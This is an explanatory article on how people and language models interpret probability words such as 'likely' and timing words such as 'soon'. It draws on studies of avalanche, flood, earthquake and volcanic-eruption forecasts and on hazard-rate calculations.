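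The word "unlikely" may also lead readers to doubt how good the evidence behind a forecast is and how far scientists agree, even when the scientists are quite sure that the probability is low. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* raises this concern about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which uses negative words for outcomes of low probability.

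### How common and how bad the event is

Readers can also take the same word to mean different probabilities for different events. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) showed this in two experiments. In one, professional weather forecasters read medical statements and judged how probable the events were. In the other, students read matched forecasts on similar subjects that differed only in how probable a separate group had judged the event to be to begin with.

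People gave neutral and high-probability words, such as "possible" and "usually", clearly higher numbers for common events than for rare ones. The base rate made much less difference for low-probability words, such as "rarely". Even the weather forecasters, who work with probabilities, showed the effect outside their own field.

The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. A simple version would be:

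reading = w × usual meaning of the word + (1 − w) × base rate

The weight the reader gives to the word is w. If w is 0.7 (an invented value) and "likely" alone means 70 percent, the reader will interpret "likely" as 67 percent for an event with a base rate of 60 percent, and as 49 percent for an event with a base rate of 1 percent. If w were the same for every word, the interpretation of "unlikely" would also differ by about 18 points between the two events. Wallsten and colleagues found a much smaller difference for words that express low probabilities, so their readers must have given those words more weight or combined word and base rate in some other way.

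On this account, readers take "likely" to mean a much lower probability when the event is rare, but "unlikely" only a slightly lower one, so the two words become closer in meaning. It is debatable whether readers should adjust this way. A seismologist who calls an earthquake "likely" has presumably already taken the base rate into account, so a reader who averages it in again counts it twice. But if seismologists use "likely" for lower probabilities when they talk about earthquakes than about rain, a reader who assumes a lower probability is closer to what they mean.

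Rare events are often severe, and severity raises the probability people read into a word, while rarity lowers it. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, traced the effect of context to both the perceived base rate and the perceived severity of the event. Disasters are usually less common than minor troubles, so an experimenter who compares the two without controlling for base rate will confuse the effects of severity and rarity. Ulmer and colleagues summarise this work and later experiments, including one by Harris and Corner in 2011. They report that, with base rates held constant, people read a higher probability into the same word when the consequences were worse.

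One explanation is politeness. In an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, "possible" suggested a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Someone who hears "possible deafness" may be correcting for the doctor's tact. Teigen notes that a doctor may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when it probably is, and that patients often recognise this. Politeness is a better explanation for consultations than for public warnings, where the speaker has less reason to spare an individual's feelings, although an official who fears causing panic might also soften the wording.

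Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, offer an alternative to the base-rate account. Their participants read an expert's numerical forecast and then said in words how certain the event felt. Their answers still varied with the context. In some of the experiments, they varied because the event seemed more or less typical of its setting, regardless of how frequent people believed it was. An avalanche seems typical of a steep, snow-loaded slope, and may feel more certain for that reason alone. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained.

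When a forecast calls a large earthquake "likely", readers therefore infer a lower probability because the event is rare and a higher one because it would be terrible. The experiments establish both effects but don't compare their sizes for earthquakes or wars, so we can't predict from them which effect would be stronger.

### Avalanche forecasters in Scotland

Avalanches are rare on any one slope but can be fatal. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of the Scottish Avalanche Information Service and 19 of its 24 active forecasters. The forecasters and some of the users estimated how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible", "likely" or "very likely".

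| Expression | Forecasters' average | Forecasters' range | Users' average, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 23 in 100 | 2 to 50 | 28 in 100 |
| Likely | 48 in 100 | 8 to 64 | 50 in 100 |
| Very likely | 72 in 100 | 28 to 90 | 72 in 100 |

Ten of the 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, whereas in other fields it usually means 60 to 80 percent. Their answers ranged from avalanches on 8 slopes in 100 to avalanches on 64, so "likely" from one forecaster can mean eight times as many avalanches as "likely" from another. The average answers of forecasters and users match well, but a climber reads a forecast written by one person, whose meaning may be far from the average.

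The wording of the question partly explains the low average. Ebert and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which asked for a number of slopes out of 100, a percentage chance or a degree of certainty. "Likely" averaged 50 in the slopes version, and its average works out at about 64 in the other two combined. People asked about 100 slopes may think of avalanches as rare and so give a lower number. All the forecasters answered the slopes version, so some of the ten might have gone above 50 percent with a different one.

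The forecasters may also have lowered their standard for "likely" because of the stakes. A 10 percent chance is very high on a slope where an avalanche could kill, and Ebert and colleagues point out that calling it "unlikely" could be irresponsible. Readers who raise their estimates for severe events would make the mismatch worse, because they would take "likely" to mean a higher probability while forecasters used it for a lower one. The Scottish averages show no such mismatch, perhaps because many of the users had decades of experience in winter sports.

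Knowledge of avalanches might also explain the low answers. On the European danger scale, "triggering is likely" belongs to the fourth of five levels. Jamieson and colleagues had earlier estimated that the chance of triggering an avalanche at that level is at most about 10 percent. By that measure, the forecaster who answered 8 in 100 was the most realistic of the 19, and the average answer of 48 was at least four times too high.

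Ebert and colleagues roughly estimated the chance of triggering an avalanche on an ordinary slope. About 10 ski tourers die in avalanches per million days of touring. If each death corresponds to about 100 triggered avalanches, and each tourer crosses one avalanche slope a day, the chance per slope is 10 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. A 10 percent chance is 100 times that. Perhaps "likely" in an avalanche forecast means "much more likely than usual". In that sense, the word is accurate at 10 percent, but a newcomer who doesn't know the usual chance can't work out the number.

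The same people also put a number on each of the five danger levels. The forecasters' averages were roughly evenly spaced, at 3, 17, 42, 64 and 82 avalanches per 100 slopes, but in studies, measured risk rises by a factor of 2 to 10 from one level to the next. People seem to spread an ordered list of words over the whole range from 0 to 100. For rare events this is a serious error, because every word on the list may belong below 10 percent. The survey also made realistic answers harder to give, since its slider accepted only whole numbers and could not register 1 in 1,000.

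### Language models

Language models also read and write probability words, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models use these words as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models from six developers to assign a whole number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 words, without mentioning any event. The researchers asked each question ten times and compared the average answers with those of Mosteller and Youtz.

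The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. Their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were higher for the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for the models and 37 for people. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, as the halving rule predicts, while the models' add up to nearly 96, an average of about 5 points more per word. That difference hardly matters for "likely", but if people put "unlikely" at 15 percent, an increase to 20 makes the event a third more probable.

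The researchers suspected a larger increase for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference averaged only 2.1 points, with a median of less than one, and was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The human benchmark combines studies from before 1990, and people may use the words differently now. Wark's analysts most often answered 20 percent for "unlikely" and 50 percent for "possibly", and those answers would also have looked inflated against this benchmark.

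A model that interprets "unlikely" as 20 percent will mislead people only if it also uses the word for a 20 percent chance. To check this, the researchers gave each model a number and asked for a fitting word, then asked the model in a separate query to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. Four models did worse than that, all of them small: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

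Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent, but it sometimes produced odd failures. When asked for a number for "almost certain", one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, instead estimated how often anyone would type such a prompt and answered 1 percent.

Context also affects models. In an earlier experiment by Belem and colleagues, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, models gave the same probability word a higher number when it came with a statement they classed as true than with one they classed as false. People did this too, but much less. The effect resembles the base-rate effect that Wallsten and colleagues found in people, and it suggests that a model would give "likely" a much lower number in a report about an event it classes as very improbable.

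Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report a far larger gap between GPT-4o and people. "Almost certain" has a value of 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for people. The values are 0.36 and 0.85 for "very likely", and 0.00 and 0.66 for "likely".

But they inferred the words' values from GPT-4o's quiz answers, without asking it what the words meant. They had it answer questions in several subjects and state its confidence in words, then checked which answers were right. A fitting procedure gave each word the value that best predicted correctness. If a word always appeared alone, that value would be the share of correct answers, leaving aside an adjustment for similar phrases. For example, if GPT-4o wrote "likely" in 100 answers and 40 were right, "likely" would get 0.40, even if the model would answer "70 percent" when asked what the word means.

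*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested models as readers, and Duan and colleagues tested them as speakers. A student might know that "likely" means about 70 percent, but say that every answer is likely to be right and get half of them wrong. That student understands the word but misjudges the answers. Both studies included GPT-4o. Its average error was only 7 points when it turned numbers into words and back, so the low values probably come more from misjudging its own answers than from misunderstanding "likely".

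The value of 0.00 for "likely" is doubtful. Taken literally, it would mean that answers marked "likely" were never right. But the published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so they may have been rescaled to fill that range, in which case 0.00 would mean only that "likely" had the lowest score. The adjustment for similar phrases may also have distorted the result. If the paper's "3-gram" similarity measures shared three-character sequences, the adjustment would pull "likely" and "unlikely" together, because one word contains the other.

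The ranking of the words is more informative than their exact values. On school mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's wording with values taken from people and compared right answers with wrong ones. The right answer had the more confident wording only 41 percent of the time, worse than chance. With the fitted values, this rose to about 60 percent. Ulmer and colleagues also found poor calibration in five commercial models, whose use of uncertainty expressions varied with the subject and the conversation.

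Duan and colleagues could fit their values because they used quiz questions with known answers, 300 from each set. Forecasts of wars or large earthquakes have far too few known outcomes to fit values the same way.

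## How can a timing word be turned into numbers?

A forecaster who doesn't know when an event will happen can use an arrival-time distribution, F(t), which gives, for each future date t, the probability that the event will have happened by then. F(t) starts at zero today and never falls. "Soon" means roughly that F(t) rises early, and there are two ways to make that exact.

### A date for a probability, or a probability for a date

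A forecaster can choose a probability and give the date by which the event is that likely to have happened, as in "a 50 percent chance before 2030". Statisticians call such a date a quantile, and the 50 percent quantile is the median. A forecaster can also choose a time window and give the probability that the event happens within it, as in "a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027".

Both statements can describe the same forecast. If a forecaster makes them on 1 January 2027, 5 percent of the probability falls in 2027 and 45 percent in the two years after that. If the event does not happen in 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 or 2029 becomes 45/95, or about 47 percent. This forecaster expects the danger to rise steeply, which a reader could not tell from either statement alone.

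For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Others gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, so they should produce the same curve of probability over time, but the 50 percent point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. An earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found the same kind of gap. Nobody knows which question gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

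The definition of the event mattered even more. The combined forecast put the 50 percent date at 2047 for all tasks but at 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

A single number is also ambiguous if the forecaster doesn't say which feature of the curve it describes. Someone with "a two-year AGI timeline" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) probably means the median, but could also mean the average wait assuming AGI arrives at all, or the most probable year.

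The most probable year for an event can differ from the median year. Forethought gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. His most probable year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he sees only a 27 percent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he sees about a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 25 years.

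When newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had changed their minds, several articles compared the group's old most probable year with a new median, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That comparison exaggerates the delay, because the most probable year comes before the median in a distribution with a long right tail. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

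### From a yearly risk to a longer window

The simplest arrival-time distribution has a constant hazard rate, h. As long as the event hasn't happened, its chance in the next short stretch of time is always the same. To find the chance over T years, cut the period into n equal steps. The event has a chance of about hT/n in each step, so the probability of getting through all of them without it is

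(1 − hT/n)ⁿ

As the steps get shorter and n grows, this approaches exp(−hT). The chance of at least one event within T years is the remainder:

p(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

| Hazard rate | Chance in 1 year | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| 1% a year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% | 69 years |
| 2% a year | 2.0% | 18% | 45% | 86% | 35 years |
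| 5% a year | 4.9% | 39% | 78% | 99% | 14 years |
| 10% a year | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% | 7 years |

At 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one event is about 18 percent over ten years and 45 percent over thirty. Multiplying 2 percent by 30 gives 60 percent, which is too high because it counts a period with two events twice. Multiplying is nearly accurate when the product is small, as with 0.1 percent a year over ten years.

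Solving the formula for h converts a forecast for one window into a forecast for another:

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

If the hazard stays constant, a 5 percent chance in one year corresponds to a hazard of 5.1 percent a year and a 40 percent chance over ten years. The forecaster who gave 5 percent for 2027 and even odds before 2030 would reject that assumption, because a constant hazard of 5.1 percent a year gives only a 14 percent chance over the three years from 2027 to 2029.

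The formula also gives the chance that a prediction would come true by luck. Jackson, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, gives the example of predicting an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within a year in a region that includes all of California. Such earthquakes happen there about 1.5 times a year, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78 percent, and a success would be weak evidence that the prediction method works.

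At Parkfield, the usual estimate is one earthquake every 22 years. With a constant hazard, that gives a 37 percent chance of an earthquake in a ten-year window. The forecast that failed there in 1992 had put the chance at 95 percent. A success would have favoured that forecast over a constant hazard by only 95 to 37, or about 2.6 to 1. The failure favoured the constant hazard by about 13 to 1, because a quiet decade had a probability of 63 percent under the constant hazard and 5 percent under the forecast. That makes the failure fairly informative, although Jackson draws only weak conclusions from failed predictions. Most of the scientists involved adjusted the forecast's parameters and kept the theory.

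### The 100-year flood

Hydrologists often state the inverse of the hazard rate, called the return period, which is the average time between events of a given size. A "100-year flood" is one that a river has a 1 percent chance of equalling or exceeding in any year. In the leaflet *100-Year Flood* (2010), the US Geological Survey (USGS) calculates that a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century the chance is about 63 percent, so more than a third of centuries would pass without such a flood.

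Despite their name, "10-year floods" come at irregular intervals. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between them averaged about ten years over 98 years of records, but ranged from 4 to 28 years. If the chance of a flood stays constant over time, about 63 percent of gaps are shorter than the average, because a few very long ones pull the average up.

The leaflet cites a resident's complaint about seeing two 100-year floods in 15 years. If each year is independent, the chance of at least two such floods at a given place in that time is about 1 percent. But USGS runs more than 7,500 streamgages, so about 70 of them should record two or more in any 15-year period, even if every estimate is correct.

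Some of the estimates will be wrong. On the Big Piney River in Missouri, the best estimate of the 100-year flood is 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400. Instead of "100-year flood", USGS prefers "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood", which is clumsy but includes both a probability and a time period.

### Events with no median

Quantiles work well for events that are almost sure to happen, such as the peak of an epidemic that has already begun, but poorly for rare events. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the median wait is ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 years. At the start of 2027, a forecaster would report the median date as 2096, and few readers would guess that the event had nearly a 10 percent chance of happening in the next ten years. The median also depends on the hazard in the 2070s and 2080s, which the forecaster knows least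 about. A lower quantile is more useful here, since the cumulative probability reaches 10 percent after only 10.5 years.

The trouble gets worse if the event may never happen. Cook (2026), in *Coming soon*, considers a pizza shop with a sign that promises it is "Coming Soon". If there is any probability ε that the shop never opens, the expected wait is

ε × ∞ + (1 − ε) × (expected wait if it opens) = ∞

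If the event has a probability ε of never happening, the mean waiting time is infinite, however small ε is. The median is still finite when ε is small, but F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t, levels off at 1 − ε, so there is no median once ε exceeds one half. For example, if a war has a 30 percent chance of ever happening, there is no date by which it is as likely as not to have begun. The forecaster can still give the probability that it will begin by the end of next year, or any other year.

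In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) told students how long various things had lasted so far, asked how long they would last in total, and analysed the median answers. For marriages, 52 percent of the students answered "forever", so the median was not a number and the researchers dropped the question from their analysis.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving the chance that the event happens at all, and then a median date for the cases in which it does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this for AGI. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Multiplying 80 percent by the 50 percent implied by the median gives a 40 percent chance by 2050. A heading in the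 same article gives the 2050 median without the condition, which a hurried reader could take to mean even odds by that year. Even odds would come in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts put the conditional probability at 75 percent. These calculations are rough, since the product of two group medians need not match any one expert's forecast.

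For a rare event, a conditional median can be misleading on its own. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and astronomers know which day it would hit. The conditional median is that day, even though the asteroid will probably miss.

### Does "soon" get nearer?

If a forecaster says in January that an event is coming soon and nothing has happened by June, the expected remaining wait may be shorter, unchanged or longer. Cook considered all three possibilities for the pizza shop. If its opening date is fixed but unknown, every day brings it one day closer. If it opens at random, like the decay of a radioactive atom, the expected wait never changes. If a long delay is a sign that something has gone wrong, the expected wait should grow. Cook favoured the last explanation for a shop that had been "coming soon" for over a year.

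A shop's owners may know its opening date, but a passer-by doesn't, and each week without an opening rules out some of the earlier possible dates. If the shop is equally likely to open on any day within 24 months, the passer-by's expected wait shrinks by only half a day for each day the shop stays closed.

A heavy-tailed distribution is a natural model for the third answer, because it gives very long waits far more probability than a constant hazard does. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Its hazard is c/t, where t is the wait so far and c is a constant (Cook, 2012, *The Lindy effect*). If the event has not come by time t, the probability that it still has not come by 2t is (1/2)ᶜ. With c = 1 this is one half, so the median further wait always equals the wait so far.

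| Model of the opening | Hazard | Median further wait after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any day within 24 months, all equally probable | Rises | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Constant hazard | Stays level | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Heavy tail, c = 1 | Falls | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Under all three models, the predicted opening date moves later as the wait goes on. Even in the first row, it moves from 15 to 18 and then 21 months after the sign went up.

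A forecaster who keeps repeating the same date is therefore making a strong claim. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, gives the example of a passenger who says throughout a train journey that it will last 50 minutes. On the standard statistical model, that answer makes sense at minute 41 if such journeys typically last 50 minutes, but at minute 49 only if they typically last 32. Elapsed time alone doesn't justify repeating the answer, though other evidence can, such as seeing the station ahead.

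People seem to know that a longer wait so far can mean either less time left or more, depending on the kind of wait. The students in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiment expected older people to have less time left, as a bell-shaped distribution of life spans implies. A heavy-tailed distribution best fitted their answers about someone on hold with a telephone box office. In the fitted curve, the total wait is 1.33 times the wait so far, so a caller who has held for 3 minutes should expect to wait one more, and one who has held for 23 should expect nearly eight more. These results are based on group medians, however. A reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, attributes most of the accuracy to averaging over many people, each of whom may have used a much cruder rule.

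### When the hazard itself is uncertain

When the hazard is constant, the expected wait stays the same as time passes only if the forecaster knows the hazard's size. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that uncertainty about the hazard is enough to make the expected wait grow. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1 per year or 0.1 per year, which correspond to average waits of 1 and 10 years. The expected wait is then 5.5 years. After a year without the event, the probability of the higher hazard falls to 29 percent and the expected wait rises to 7.4 years, even though the hazard itself has not changed.

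The same reasoning applies to whether the event will happen at all. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the pizza shop never opens, and that otherwise it has a constant hazard and an average wait of three months. After six months without an opening, the chance that it never opens has risen to 28 percent, and after a year to 74 percent. From about the ninth month, the wait has no median because the shop will more likely than not never open. If it does open, the expected wait is still three months, so "soon" could honestly describe the owners' plans even when customers are right to give up.

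Seismologists have argued over whether a long quiet period brings the next large earthquake closer. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, show that the answer depends on how quickly the probability of very long gaps between earthquakes falls off. As the quiet continues, the expected wait eventually shrinks if this probability falls faster than under a constant hazard, and eventually grows if it falls more slowly. Under the lognormal, a commonly used distribution, the expected wait shrinks at first and later lengthens. The build-up of strain on a fault suggests that the wait should shrink, but stress from earthquakes on neighbouring faults could make the gaps irregular enough for it to grow.

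A forecaster who calls a large earthquake "overdue" has assumed that the hazard rises with time since the last one. This assumption is hard to test because doing so requires gaps between earthquakes longer than any that seismologists have observed, and most faults have too few past earthquakes to check.

### Aftershocks and a falling hazard

Seismologists know much more about how the hazard from aftershocks changes over time. On 22 February 2011, a magnitude 6.1 earthquake devastated Christchurch, New Zealand, 171 days after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake nearby. In *Do Aftershock Probabilities Decay With Time?*, Michael (2012) recalls thinking that it was "a bit late for this to be an aftershock" and then immediately dismissing the thought.

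The rate of aftershocks falls roughly as K/t, where t is the time since the main earthquake and K is a constant. When the hazard changes, the area under the hazard curve replaces hT in the formula:

p = 1 − exp(−area under the hazard curve)

If the hazard is K/t, the area under its curve between times a and b is K ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of the two times. An aftershock is therefore as likely between one and two years after the main earthquake as between one and two days after it. Michael argues that people ask less precise questions about the distant future, so the time windows they ask about widen as the hazard falls. If the windows widen in proportion to t, the probability of an aftershock within each window stays the same.

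Michael then calculated the chance of a large aftershock (no more than one magnitude unit smaller than the main earthquake) in the periods that matter for disaster recovery.

| Time since the main earthquake | Large aftershock, standard model | Large aftershock, faster decay | Unrelated earthquake of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 14 days (emergency) | 61% | 35% | 0.04% |
| 14 days to 1 year (restoration) | 33% | 10% | 1% |
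| 1 to 3 years (reconstruction) | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 to 10 years (redevelopment) | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| 10 to 50 years (long term) | 13% | 1% | 33% |

Under the standard model, the average daily hazard is about 7,000 times lower in the last period than in the first. But the last period is about 1,000 times longer, so the chance of at least one large aftershock falls only from 61 percent to 13 percent. The median wait is less than two weeks, which most people would call "soon". A town that has no large aftershock in those two weeks still has about a 54 percent chance of at least one before the fiftieth year.

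That figure depends heavily on how quickly the rate decays. In the standard model, the rate falls as 1/t^1.08. In the faster-decaying model, the exponent rises to 1.34 after ten days, and the chance for the same town drops from 54 percent to about 14 percent. Seismologists estimated both models from much shorter sequences. Aftershocks of the 1891 Nobi earthquake in Japan followed a single decay law for 77 years, but records that long are rare.

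## Where in a time window do people expect the event?

A forecast of "a 30 percent chance within the next week" gives a probability and a deadline, but readers still have to guess how much of the chance falls on each day. This matters to anyone deciding whether to act today or on Friday. Psychologists and hazard scientists in New Zealand have found that people tend to expect the event late in the window. Their figures also suggest that people make a bigger mistake by treating each part of the window as nearly as dangerous as the whole.

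### An eruption in the next ten years

In an exercise that ended in March 2008, New Zealand's emergency services rehearsed the weeks before an eruption in Auckland, which stands on a volcanic field. Scientists used "in" and "within" interchangeably in their bulletins. In one, they wrote that an eruption was "likely in the next 2-3 days" if the magma kept rising at the same rate.

In *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) followed up the exercise with an online survey. They recruited 179 people in New Zealand and abroad through emails, bulletins and notice boards. Of these, 92 were scientists and two did not say. The other 85 were non-scientists, including civil defence officials, emergency workers and utility staff.

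Participants read that volcanologists saw a 68 to 88 percent chance of an explosive eruption "in the next 10 years" (or, for about half the participants, "within the next 10 years"). They imagined that it was 1 January of year 1 and rated the likelihood of an eruption in each of six years. The scale had seven steps, from "extremely unlikely" (1) through "medium likelihood" (4) and "likely" (5) to "virtually certain" (7).

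Among those who read "in", 23 people rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, 6 rated year 1 as more likely, and 45 gave both years the same rating. Among those who read "within", the figures were 16, 8 and 48. The difference between the two years was statistically significant for "in" but not for "within" (p = 0.18).

| Average rating | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 15 (outside the window) |
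|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the next 10 years" | 4.60 | 4.76 | 4.92 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 4.77 |
| "Within the next 10 years" | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.85 | 4.90 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

The average rose only slightly from year 1 to year 10, by about half a step with "in" and by less than a fifth of a step with "within".

Doyle and colleagues suggested that "within" might be a remedy. This is plausible because "in ten years" can mean "ten years from now", although "in the next ten years" normally can't. But they tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Among the people who rated the two years differently, 79 percent favoured year 10 with "in" and 67 percent with "within". A chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

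A second study, *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* by Doyle, McClure and colleagues, tested the remedy on windows of less than a week, the kind that matter most in an emergency. People again rated the event as less likely today than at the end of the window, and "within" did not correct this. Scientists and non-scientists did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the short window may hide an effect of the wording that exists in longer ones. A simpler explanation is that the wording never had much effect.

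### Every year "likely"

The ratings in the 2011 survey are more striking for how high they are than for how they change from year to year. If the hazard rate is constant, a 68 to 88 percent chance over ten years is an 11 to 19 percent chance each year. The survey's seven response words came from a scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), on which 11 to 19 percent is "unlikely". Only about one participant in eight chose that word for year 1, while 65 percent of the "within" group and 58 percent of the "in" group chose "likely" or something stronger.

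"Likely" starts at 66 percent on that scale. If every year had a 66 percent chance of an eruption, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 99.998 percent, far above what the volcanologists had said.

Many participants probably chose a word that suited the ten-year figure and applied it to each single year. That would help explain why nearly two-thirds rated years 1 and 10 the same. These people look unbiased in the researchers' comparison because they didn't favour the end of the window. But anyone who called both years "likely" overstated the risk in year 1 several times over, which is a much bigger error than the half-step shift in the "in" group.

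Some participants may have taken "in year 10" to mean "by year 10". For them, rising ratings would be correct, because the chance that an eruption has happened grows with time. This reading can't explain the whole pattern, because a cumulative chance never falls, whereas both averages dropped by about a third of a step between year 10 and year 15. Participants who read the question this way should also have called year 1 "unlikely".

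It is also unclear whether people should rate every year as equally likely. Doyle and colleagues state that the rules of probability make years 1 and 10 equally likely, but that follows only if the hazard is constant and a second eruption would count as much as the first. If the question is when the *first* eruption will come, a constant hazard makes year 1 more likely, at 11 to 19 percent against 3 or 4 percent for year 10. If magma is slowly approaching the surface, the hazard rises, and a volcanologist could reasonably favour year 10.

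Another bulletin from the Auckland exercise described this kind of rising hazard. It gave a 25 to 50 percent chance of an eruption within 24 hours and a 75 to 90 percent chance within 48. For any values in those ranges, if there is no eruption on the first day, the chance of one on the second is at least 50 percent. An official who expected the eruption on the second day had read the bulletin correctly.

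### What the participants took the words to mean

Perhaps participants used "likely" loosely, for a yearly risk well above normal, as Scottish avalanche forecasters seem to do. In another part of the 2011 survey, which is relevant here, participants saw each of the seven expressions in a sentence without any context. They used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability and the lowest and highest values the expression could mean.

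| Expression | IPCC range (2001) | Best estimate inside the range | Lowest and highest values both inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | Under 1% | 7% of people | 4% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 64% | 6% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 71% | 19% |
| Medium likelihood | 33–66% | 87% | 39% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 64% | 10% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 31% | 1% |
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | 5% | 2% |

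Almost two-thirds put "likely" between 66 and 90 percent, so most did not ordinarily use the word for a 15 percent chance. They may still have used it differently when thinking about an eruption, because context changes how people read such words. We can't fully separate a loose use of "likely" from a failure to scale the probability down using ratings in words. The researchers could have distinguished the two by asking for a percentage for each year.

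The table also shows that the scale works badly for rare events. About 93 percent of participants took "extremely unlikely" to mean 1 percent or more, although the IPCC defines it as less than 1 percent. Doyle and colleagues note that the slider may have contributed to the poor results at both extremes.

Scientists did better than non-scientists on "very unlikely", where 72 percent gave a best estimate inside the IPCC range, against 54 percent of non-scientists. They seemed to do worse on "likely", where 39 percent of scientists and 17 percent of non-scientists gave lowest and highest values that both lay outside the range. But scientists may have allowed for more variation in how people use the words. Someone who said that "likely" could mean anything from 50 to 95 percent would fail this measure, even though those values enclose the whole IPCC range. The results for "medium likelihood"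 suggest that this happened often, because a quarter of scientists gave lowest and highest values that were both outside the range, but only an eighth gave a best estimate outside it.

Doyle's team concluded that volcanologists needed their own probability translation table, based on how non-scientists use the terms. GeoNet, which monitors New Zealand's geological hazards, later adopted a table based on how the general population understands these terms, as Doyle and Potter (2016) describe in *Methodology for the development of a probability translation table for GeoNet*.

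### Earthquakes and aftershocks

Earthquakes are a better test than the imaginary volcano, because seismologists know more about how the hazard changes. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, gave 102 people in Wellington an expert forecast of an earthquake there within 50 years, and gave 98 people in Christchurch a forecast of a large aftershock. Both groups then estimated the risk in separate intervals of the window.

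The Wellington group judged the earthquake more likely towards the end of the 50 years. The Christchurch estimates rose at first and then levelled off. *Earthquake risk over time windows* (Velluppillai, 2013), a master's thesis, appears to report the same study. It gives the Christchurch window as 12 months and describes the increase over the first three intervals as slight.

A gradual build-up of strain might justify some of the Wellington group's increase. The Christchurch answers are harder to defend, because the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. If the 12-month window opened two years after the February 2011 earthquake, the first three months would carry about 35 percent more risk than the last three, so the estimates should have gradually fallen. People who expected aftershocks to become more likely as time passed, or to build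 up like strain on a fault, were mistaken.

Here too, some participants may have been thinking cumulatively. The chance that an aftershock has happened *by* a given month rises quickly at first and then more slowly, much as the Christchurch estimates did. McClure and colleagues instead attribute the answers to base rates and to people's own theories of how earthquakes work, which would explain why the answers differed between the two cities.

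### Adding a nearer deadline

On 21 July 2013 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck beneath Cook Strait, about 50 kilometres from Wellington. The research institute GNS Science put the chance of another earthquake above magnitude 6.0 at 30 percent within a week. It also gave a 20 percent chance for the first 24 hours, NZ Herald reported. Researchers call the shorter period an "anchoring" window because it is meant to focus readers' attention on the near future.

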